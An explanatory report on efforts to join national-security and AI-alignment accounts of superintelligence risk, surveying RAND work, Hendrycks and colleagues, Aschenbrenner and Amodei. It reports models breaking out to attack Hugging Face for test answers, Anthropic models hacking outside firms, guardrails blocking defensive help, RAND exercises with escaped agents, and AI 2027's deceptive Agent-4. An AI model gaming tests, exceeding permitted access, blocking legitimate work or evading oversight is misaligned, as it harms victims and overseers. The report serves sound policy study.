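# Attempts to join national-security and alignment views of superintelligence risk, 2024 to 2026

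## Two accounts of the danger and the works that try to join them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two groups have studied mostly different things that might go wrong if somebody builds it. National-security analysts ask how the balance of power would change if one state had it and its rivals did not. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, ask whether anyone could control it. From 2024 to 2026, several authors tried to fit both worries into one framework. They include former laboratory staff, company heads, and analysts at RAND, an American research organisation with a long record in defence policy.

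### The security account

Security analysts begin with the fact that no authority stands above states. Each state therefore looks after its own safety, which depends on its power relative to others, so a rival's gain is a threat even if the rival means no harm today.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Capable AI agents do the work of skilled staff, so a state with more AI chips has, in effect, more workers. The same agents can speed up weapons research. The paper distinguishes two degrees of military advantage that might follow. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack, but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have little left to fear, because its AI had located the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or perfected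 a missile shield.

The expectation of such a lead can be enough to cause a war. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, warned that governments will act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities and intentions, and that those beliefs may be wrong. As precedents, Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

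President Trump put the competitive view bluntly in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Many security analysts would not put it that way. Mitre, for example, sees the history of military innovation as evidence that adopting a technology well matters more than reaching it first.

### The alignment account

Alignment researchers start from the fact that developers train AI systems rather than programming their goals directly. Developers then test how a system behaves, but the tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over such concerns, told the Associated Press that developers are building a mind "without understanding what it wants, or thinks, or the way it thinks".

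If a weak system's goals come out slightly wrong, its owners notice and correct it. A system much more capable than its owners, whatever their nationality, might have both the means and a reason to stop them from correcting it, since it cannot reach its objective if they switch it off.

People who accept the argument disagree about how pessimistic to be. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, calls controlling systems much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI research run itself at full speed with today's safeguards.

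The worry gained a concrete example in 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited an unknown flaw in a piece of network software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find the test answers. No rival state was involved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects treating the attack as a fault of one company's testing, even though it hurt nobody and did little damage. Amodei expects that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines. This forecast is about stronger systems, and the incident supports only the part about motive, because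 the models attacked targets that nobody had given them.

### One event seen from both sides

Suppose the leading laboratory in State A tells its government that AI systems will do all of its AI research from next month, and State B's intelligence service finds out. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, State A would get through a decade of AI development in a year. The scenario is plausible. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

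A security analyst in B advises the government to find out how far A has got, speed up B's own programme, and prepare to disrupt A's data centres while that is still possible. An analyst in A reasons the same way and advises the government to guard the laboratory against spies and saboteurs, warn B off, and keep going, because a pause would give B the time it needs.

An alignment researcher could give both governments the same warning: A is about to let systems it cannot fully check design systems it can check even less, and a flaw in one generation may pass into the next faster than anyone can look for it. The researcher would advise A not to start, or to go one generation at a time and have outsiders examine each. B would be advised not to respond with a crash programme of its own, because a second project out of control would not protect it from the first.

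Some of this advice conflicts directly. Secrecy protects A's lead but also keeps out the people who could check A's safeguards. Sabotage by B delays A, which the alignment researcher wants, but A may then cut corners to make up the lost months.

The two accounts are much easier to join when thinking about a rival's project than when thinking about one's own. Suppose A is building superintelligence and B is its rival. If A loses control of the system, B is in danger, and if A keeps control, B is at A's mercy. B has grounds to object either way and need not decide which outcome is more likely. A does have to estimate how likely each outcome is, because it wins if it keeps control and is ruined if it does not.

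### Terms

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Authors define AGI and superintelligence differently. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition" across many tasks, which sets no boundary between AGI and superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr uses "superintelligence" for AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans and some of them dramatically better. A system could meet that description years before it met the definition of superintelligence at the start of this section, so a government watching for Mazarr's superintelligence would issue a warning earlier.

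American officials use "super intelligence" differently again, for systems that are not superintelligence in the sense used here. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the order gives the new name to everything US law already calls AI, including machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. A program that recommends films would therefore qualify.

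Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down powerful AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to it. Society may hand over decisions bit by bit until it cannot take them back, somebody may release a dangerous system on purpose, or automated research may accidentally advance faster than its safeguards. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as distinct from research that AI only assists.

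A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a rival's attack that seems about to begin. An attack on a laboratory would nearly always be preventive, which is harder to justify. Pacing means deliberately slowing or spacing out the steps of frontier AI development without a general halt. Verification covers how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit.

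### Nuclear deterrence in brief

Several of the works that try to join the two accounts borrow from nuclear strategy. Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers knows that if it attacks, the other will destroy it in return. This requires each to have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move launchers about. Strategists call the situation stable when no major power sees a gain in striking first. Missile defences can upset that stability. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 would be enough to deter the attack, unless the attacker also had a shield that could stop 95. Because a shield may make a first strike thinkable, the rival has reason to build more missiles or to strike before the shield is finished. In the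 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences so that each stayed open to the other's retaliation, but the United States withdrew in 2002.

### The joining works

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on safeguards and outside audits on the day of the renaming order. At the same White House event, it reports, he said of the competition that there would be "a winner and a loser". Raising both worries at one event does not connect them, but the works below try to reason about control and rivalry together, or supply parts of such an analysis.

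- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage and wants the free world to get there first, with alignment still to be solved on the way.
- February 2025: the RAND paper behind Mitre's testimony, written with Joel Predd, which puts loss of control on a list of national-security problems.
- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states expect rivals to disable any AI project that seeks dominance or risks loss of control.
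- 2025: Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess MAIM from RAND.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a scenario in which a race with China shapes how carefully an American company handles misaligned AI.
- September 2025: Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, examine what the race could do to relations between states.
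- October 2025: Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on exercises that put participants through an AGI crisis.
- 2026: Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without either winning the race or slowing it.
- 2026: Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and adds the risks of misalignment and misuse.
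- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treats AI as a strategic weapon of states while Anthropic calls for binding audits.
- July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories ask the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI research.
- July 2026: Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience and risk management part of competing.
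- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei sets out steps from outside evaluators in companies to coordination between governments.
- November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds its successors.

### Six disputed questions

1. Who is the adversary? It may be a rival government, the AI system itself, or the race that drives both governments on. The answer decides which tools make sense. Threats can deter a government, which has cities and an economy to lose. Nobody knows whether they would deter a system that has slipped its owners' control.

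2. How likely is loss of control compared with war? Someone who puts war at 20 per cent and loss of control at 1 per cent will accept a much faster race than someone with the figures reversed, and the two may agree on everything else.

3. Does a national lead make AI safer? A leader with a margin could spend it on caution at the critical moment. It could also spend it on staying ahead, or provoke the rival into hurrying. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, while Coxon wants the United States and China to slow down together and thinks that racing China could be "equally dangerous".

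4. Where does the danger line lie? Hendrycks and his co-authors put great weight on the step from assisted to fully automated research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its next generation was already the main driver of faster progress. If the change comes by degrees, there may be no single day on which a state crosses the line.

5. Can anyone verify limits? Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium largely because nobody could check it, yet they hope that AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies. Amodei relies on evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's. Whether Washington or Beijing would admit such people from the other side is a harder matter.

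6. Should states race, deter or restrain? Aschenbrenner would race, Hendrycks and his co-authors would deter while still competing, and Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. An answer here usually rests on answers to the other five, though authors do not always give them.

### Resolved or relabelled

People who adopt each other's vocabulary can look as if they agree. The following sections use a test, devised for this report, to tell whether they do. A disagreement is resolved if both sides now give the same answer or agree on what evidence would decide it. It is relabelled if the sides still disagree but use the same word in different senses, or accept the same framework but differ on a number they leave unstated. Applying the test means removing the shared word and asking what each side would do in a particular case, and at what odds.

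Two parents who disagree about whether their daughter may drive alone at night might settle on "when she is ready". If her mother means the day she passes her driving test and her father means a year later, the argument will start again on the evening of the test. They might instead agree that she may go once the risk of an accident is small enough to be worth the convenience. But if her father privately puts that risk at one in a hundred and her mother puts it at one in ten thousand, they still disagree about when she may go. They can resolve this by both settling on fifty hours of practice, or by agreeing beforehand to accept the instructor's verdict.

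The July 2026 letter's signatories agree that tools for pacing should exist, but the word "pacing" hides an open dispute over whether to use them. The Decoder reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response.

The evidence also has to arrive before governments decide whether to begin an intelligence recursion. Two governments might correctly agree that running one would settle whether humans can control it, but Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that nobody can run repeated large-scale trials of its later stages without risking disaster. Agreeing to wait for that result leaves the governments as far apart as before on whether to begin, so it does not count as a resolution under the test.

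## Loss of control as an item on a list of national-security threats

A security analyst who takes the alignment worry seriously can add loss of control to the list of dangers a government must guard against. Mitre and Predd did this in February 2025, and Mitre took their list to the Senate a month later. Such a list is easy to agree on because someone can accept it without deciding how likely loss of control is or what a state should give up to avoid it. It therefore leaves open most of what security analysts and alignment researchers disagree about.

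### RAND's five problems

Mitre asked the senators to imagine a leading laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. AGI of this kind would raise five problems for national security:

1. Wonder weapons. One state might suddenly gain a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike" so thorough that the victim could not launch a cyberattack in return.
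2. Systemic shifts in power. AGI might change what wins wars without producing any single weapon. It could, for instance, help those who search for submarines more than those who hide them, or make large numbers of cheap drones worth more than a few accurate missiles.
3. Non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction. A "malicious mentor" could take an untrained person through each step. Mitre adds that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, though AI agents may come to do some of the work too.
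4. Artificial entities with agency. An AGI that programs well might get out onto the world's networks and act there beyond human control. If it were misaligned it could do harm that nobody intended, and in the extreme case it would resist being turned off.
5. Instability. States racing for AGI may end up at war because of what they believe about each other's progress, whether or not they are right.

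Mitre describes the danger from artificial entities much as alignment researchers do, and cites one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on why a machine might resist shutdown. But Mitre treats the danger as a defence planner would. The AGI is a possible "independent actor on the global stage", a category that also includes states and terrorists. In recorded remarks that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre urges the government to prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

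A contingency plan takes effect after something has gone wrong, while alignment researchers mostly want to find out, before anyone depends on a system, whether training has given it the wrong goals. A government could have an excellent plan for an escaped AI without knowing whether the next model will try to escape.

In a talk in June 2025, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For instance, a government that fears a rival's wonder weapon may hurry its own laboratories, which leaves them less time to look for misalignment and alarms the rival.

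A real example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's best models to help with its defence, but they refused. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports Hugging Face's complaint that the models' guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Guardrails against hacking keep dangerous skills from people who would misuse them, but in this case they hindered a company defending itself against another company's AI.

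Some in Washington might favour a ban on Chinese models for the sake of American power, but such a ban would have left Hugging Face even worse off. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, who says that the other open models with comparable coding skills are also Chinese.

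### Rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI

Hendrycks and colleagues use a shorter list: rival states, rogue actors (terrorists and small pariah states) and AI systems that have escaped human control. The first category covers wonder weapons, shifts in power and most of what Mitre calls instability. Instability is therefore not a separate item, which matters because the paper relies on threats of sabotage to keep the peace. A reader who started from Mitre's list might count those threats as a source of instability.

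The paper describes how humans might lose control in far more detail than Mitre's testimony does. The first of its three routes is gradual dependence, in which people hand over control without anyone seizing it. Firms that let AI make decisions beat those that wait for their managers, so other firms copy them. The AI begins with e-mail and ends up running departments and supply chains, while people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. By then, switching the systems off would be as impractical as switching off the power grid. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without automated defences may be no match for one that has them.

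Loss of control could also begin with one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Someone has already tried this with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues think a stronger agent could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and spend it on running more copies of itself in scattered data centres.

The remaining route to loss of control is an intelligence recursion that advances faster than its safeguards. Rivalry makes this more dangerous, because a government that fears defeat may accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000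 times higher than that.

Security institutions are better equipped for some of these routes to loss of control than for others. An unleashed agent resembles a terrorist attack because there is a culprit to catch and model files to guard. A recursion resembles a weapons programme, with a site and an owner that a rival can watch and threaten. Gradual dependence has no attacker and doesn't happen at any one moment. Each step makes some company or army stronger, so a ministry that measures security by national strength would count it as a gain.

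The paper proposes three policies: deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is aimed mainly at rival states and nonproliferation at rogue actors, but no policy is devoted to loss of control. Instead, measures against it are spread across all three. Deterrence includes the threat of sabotage under MAIM, which is supposed to discourage recursive AI self-improvement. Nonproliferation includes technical safeguards, and competitiveness includes legal rules for AI agents. Competitiveness also involves bringing AI into states' economies and armed forces, which would gradually make states more dependent on AI unless the legal rules held.

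Hendrycks and colleagues also divide each area of policy into a "tame" technical part and a "wicked" part that engineering alone cannot settle. Three rows of their table, in simplified form, give the idea:

| Area | Tame part | Wicked part |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Train AI systems to refuse harmful requests | Get countries to cooperate on nonproliferation, and companies to check who their customers are |
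| Deterrence | Prepare cyberattacks on data centres | Define what would trigger an attack, signal it to rivals and watch their projects |
| Loss of control | Find ways to make today's AI follow instructions | Steer a fast-changing population of AI systems through a recursion and look for failures nobody has foreseen |

### Is control a puzzle or a process?

A tame problem has clear boundaries and a clear test of success, so researchers can experiment until they solve it. A wicked problem has neither, and each attempted solution may create new difficulties. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling a recursion to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. A good founding charter will not prevent the drift, so someone has to keep watching for it and correcting it. They expect control of AI to come from a similar continual process, and think it is a mistake to wait for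 AI researchers to "solve" it.

An alignment researcher could accept continual oversight but would ask what the overseers can see. Auditors can read an institution's accounts, but people overseeing an AI more capable than they are may be unable to follow its work. In that case, more inspections will help little, because the overseers lack a technical method for telling whether the system is doing what they want or only appearing to.

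Some invented figures show how the process and the method depend on each other. If each generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of being as controllable as the one before, the chance that control survives twenty generations is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If overseers check every generation and catch four out of five failures in time to repair them, the failure rate per generation drops from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance that control survives all twenty rises to about 82 per cent.

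Hendrycks and colleagues want this kind of checking, and it more than doubles the odds of success. But the improvement depends entirely on the assumption that a check catches four failures in five. Someone still has to invent a check that good, and it may catch fewer failures as the systems become more capable than the people using it. The remaining 18 per cent risk is also about 60,000 times Compton's limit.

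Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They write that controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, and that today's safeguards are only somewhat reliable. But two people can agree that the problem is wicked and still disagree about whether to start a recursion. An official may reason that no complete solution will ever exist, so the state should go ahead and manage problems as they arise, as it does with crime. An alignment researcher may reason that nobody should begin a process with no second chance until the first step is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to the researcher, since they want the risk kept near Compton's limit, but an official can easily call the problem wicked without accepting that limit.

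### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how American officials might respond if AI agents escaped. Predd and colleagues describe four two-hour runs, held over a two-month period starting in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

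The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government does not know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. They are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

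Seven current or former heads of government bodies and other principals took part in the four runs, as did ten current or former government staff and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run came from government, but only one of the twelve participants in the third was an official.

In the first turn, participants' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they thought it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they thought it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they thought it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

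The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask it for deep cooperation at the same time. Suppose the intelligence agencies think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is responsible and a 40 per cent chance that a rogue AI is. If the president acts against China, there is a 40 per cent chance of making an enemy of the country whose help the United States most needs, while the rogue AI agents keep spreading.

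Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to hit back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which knock out electronics. All four also thought cooperation with China was vital and wanted a back channel set up in advance. Many participants doubted that any response would work once the agents had spread so far.

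Besides identifying the attacker, participants wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. If a Chinese laboratory had lost control of its own agents, "China" and "a rogue AI" would both correctly identify the attacker. The United States would then need help from the Chinese government, whose laboratory had caused the deaths.

An exercise like this can show what experienced people ask for and which of their decisions depend on facts they don't have. Attribution dominated all four runs even though the groups differed, so this is a fairly solid finding about how American policymakers and analysts think. The exercise is not evidence of how likely a loss of control is, because the designers wrote one into the script. It also provides little evidence of what Beijing would do, since every participant played an American official.

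The script also starts after control has been lost. For an alignment researcher, the decisions that matter most come earlier, when a laboratory chooses what to train and whether to trust its own tests. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a frontier laboratory. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

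### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Real cases to compare with these exercises emerged about a year later. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test sessions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* reports that Anthropic found its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. BTPM attributes Anthropic's cases to human error and reports that, according to Anthropic, nothing indicated that its models were trying to cheat, whereas OpenAI's were. One of Anthropic's models stopped without being told to when it identified its target as real. OpenAI's case is therefore stronger evidence that a model may pursue a goal by means its developer never allowed.

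Neither case was a full loss of control. The models that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, so the company could still switch them off. The agents in Robot Insurgency, by contrast, had copies everywhere.

The real incidents did resemble RAND's exercise, though, in how hard it was for victims to identify the attacker. Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them in late July, though the earliest incidents dated from April. The victims learned the truth because the developers investigated and then admitted their role. If a developer had kept quiet after a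 more damaging attack, officials might have been left guessing whether China was responsible, as participants were in the first turn of RAND's exercise.

The attack on Hugging Face also did not fit the division between threats from rival states and threats from uncontrolled AI. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that an American model attacked an American company, which got help from a Chinese model.

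Officials found it harder to treat loss of control as a hypothetical threat after the July 2026 attack. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Toner and proposes that American officials open talks with China by briefing Chinese officials on the attack.

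Experts who spoke to Gallagher and colleagues disagreed about which danger the incidents had revealed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many in cybersecurity would call Anthropic's mistake sloppy, and that an ordinary security firm might face lawsuits for it. Gregory Allen, who used to direct AI strategy at the Pentagon, saw a new category of risk and said nobody knew how widespread autonomous hacking by AI already was. Remler warned that Chinese systems would soon be able to attack American organisations on their own. All three could be right, but a government with a limited budget would spend it on safer test environments if it listened to Martin, on hunting for rogue agents if it listened to Allen, and on defences against China if it listened to Remler.

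### Which problems favour cooperation

In August 2025, RAND researchers Chase and Marcellino considered how the five problems affect relations between the United States and China. They concluded that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably make both countries better able to avoid unwanted outcomes (RAND, *Reducing AI Risks*, 2025). They did not expect cooperation to arise by itself and wanted a deliberate diplomatic effort to begin immediately.

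The incentives to cooperate differ from problem to problem. A wonder weapon is valuable to one country because the other lacks it, and a shift in power that favours one tends to hurt the other, so the two have little reason to cooperate on either problem. Weapons in the hands of non-experts and uncontrolled AI are the most promising subjects for talks because they threaten both countries. A terrorist's engineered virus could kill people in both, and an AI agent loose in the world's power grids could black out both. Instability falls somewhere between, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war, yet each may hope to gain from the other's fear of one.

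The American and Chinese governments may still want different things. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably fears a rushed American model more than anything from China's own laboratories. That gives Beijing a stronger reason to want American restraint than to accept limits itself. The report also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that the Chinese have many different definitions of "loss of control". The two governments could therefore promise to prevent it and mean different events. Experts from the two countries have begun to work on this by discussing terminology, as well as the risks themselves, in unofficial talks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

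### The same list with opposite rankings

The main objection to lists of threats is that they don't weight the threats by importance. Two officials can both accept Mitre's five problems and still disagree about which is most worrying, which becomes apparent as soon as they have to choose between priorities.

Two hypothetical officials are considering a six-month delay for safety testing. They agree that it would cut the risk of losing control by a quarter and raise the chance of China gaining a decisive lead by five percentage points. The first official puts the risk of losing control at 2 per cent and the second at 40 per cent, so the delay would reduce it by half a percentage point on the first estimate and by ten points on the second. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, the first should reject the delay and the second should accept it. The first might still accept it if he thinks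 losing control would be more than ten times as bad as Chinese dominance, which is reasonable if he expects loss of control to end in human extinction. The list of threats includes neither these estimates nor a comparison of how bad the outcomes would be.

Another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, suggests that real policy discussions divide in this way. In its six runs, participants were told that China had launched a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Predd and colleagues report that participants who saw falling behind China as the greater threat recommended holding China back or speeding up American development. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

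Everyone had the same scenario, so the facts supplied do not explain why they disagreed. Differences in how they weighed the risks might explain it, but this is less clear, because someone who already wanted to race may have played down the risk to humanity to justify racing. A list of threats would not settle the argument in that case either.

The specialists who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues also disagree about whether AGI will overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. In Mitre's terms, the first is a worry about wonder weapons and the second is a worry about non-experts.

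The lists are defensible despite this objection, because governments have to notice a danger before they can weigh it, and nobody has reliable odds for an event that has never happened. Mitre offers the five problems as a rubric for judging a defence strategy, and a strategy that ignores uncontrolled AI fails it whatever the odds. Some measures, such as hardening power and water systems, are worth having under almost any ranking of the problems. The objection is strong when a measure eases one problem and worsens another, as Mitre warns can happen.

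Compton's limit of three in a million is the closest thing to a weight in either list. But Hendrycks and colleagues propose it as a standard for states to meet, and they concede that, without coordination, whether a state starts a recursion depends on its own estimate of the risk. A government that privately puts the risk at one in a million could therefore start one and believe it was respecting the limit.

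RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) later tried a different approach in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They name two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI systems, and relations between competing powers must stay stable enough for anyone to arrange this. They call the conditions interdependent, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more overall. The official deciding on the six-month delay still needs estimates of how much it would reduce stability and how much it would increase control.

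## Whether a national lead makes AI safer

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that if the United States is far enough ahead of China, it can stop for six months of safety testing and still reach superintelligence first. He takes the problem of controlling AI seriously, but he recommends much of what a hawkish security analyst would: secrecy, speed and a government project.

### The argument for a lead

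Aschenbrenner spreads his case over several chapters. Put in order, the steps are:

1. Superintelligence is near. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Extending the trend, he found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then fit a decade of progress in algorithms into one year.
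2. It gives a decisive advantage. A state with a lead of a couple of years could disarm even a nuclear rival.
3. China can compete. It builds power stations faster than the United States does, and its spies could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories.
4. Alignment is unsolved but solvable.
5. A healthy lead buys the time to solve it.
6. The US government should therefore direct the work itself, at secure sites and with democratic allies. Private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies, and nobody should trust a chief executive with such a weapon.

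The claims about China and military advantage come from the security account of the danger, and the claim about alignment comes from the other account. The lead connects the two because it keeps China from getting superintelligence first and also gives the United States time to be cautious. Aschenbrenner talks of "cashing in" part of the lead, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence recursion, or by moving much of the project's computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. The United States could do this with a two-year lead, but he expects that with a two-month lead it would race through its own recursion for fear of China's.

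Pausing for safety shortens a country's lead. A country that leads by 24 months and pauses for six is still 18 months ahead, which Aschenbrenner would probably consider enough for military dominance. The same pause would erase a six-month lead. The argument that a national lead makes AI safer therefore depends heavily on whether the lead is long enough for a country to pause and still win.

The argument also requires China to be a strong enough competitor to justify hurrying, yet still fall two years behind. Aschenbrenner reconciles these by arguing that most of China's threat depends on theft. If the laboratories keep their secrets, he expects American algorithms to provide as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. If progress is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power each year, that is a lead of one to two years.

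### Amodei's coalition and the Commission's project

Amodei made a related argument in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and use it to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also quotes Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without an equal.

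Besides seeking a military lead, the coalition in Amodei's plan would offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries in return for supporting its strategy, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar bargain with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful uses of superintelligence, and China would agree not to build its own. In 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to stay ahead but also called for AI development to slow down.

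In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A project that followed this wording would have the lead that Aschenbrenner wants, but no instruction to use any of it for safety. According to Katzke and Futerman, the recommendation had little effect on policy at first, because most policymakers in Washington wanted a general technological edge over China and had no plan for superintelligence in particular.

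The idea of an AI race was already familiar in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it partly to a national commission that called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission.

### A race that the AI systems win

Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years almost month by month, and much of it resembles Aschenbrenner's forecast. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates most of its own research by mid-2027 and makes progress ten times faster than before. China steals one of its models, and both governments start to treat the situation as a military emergency.

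Then OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, is not pursuing the goals they tried to give it. The evidence is inconclusive, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the people in charge keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The American and Chinese systems eventually make a deal, and humanity dies out. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can follow. The United States stays ahead, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

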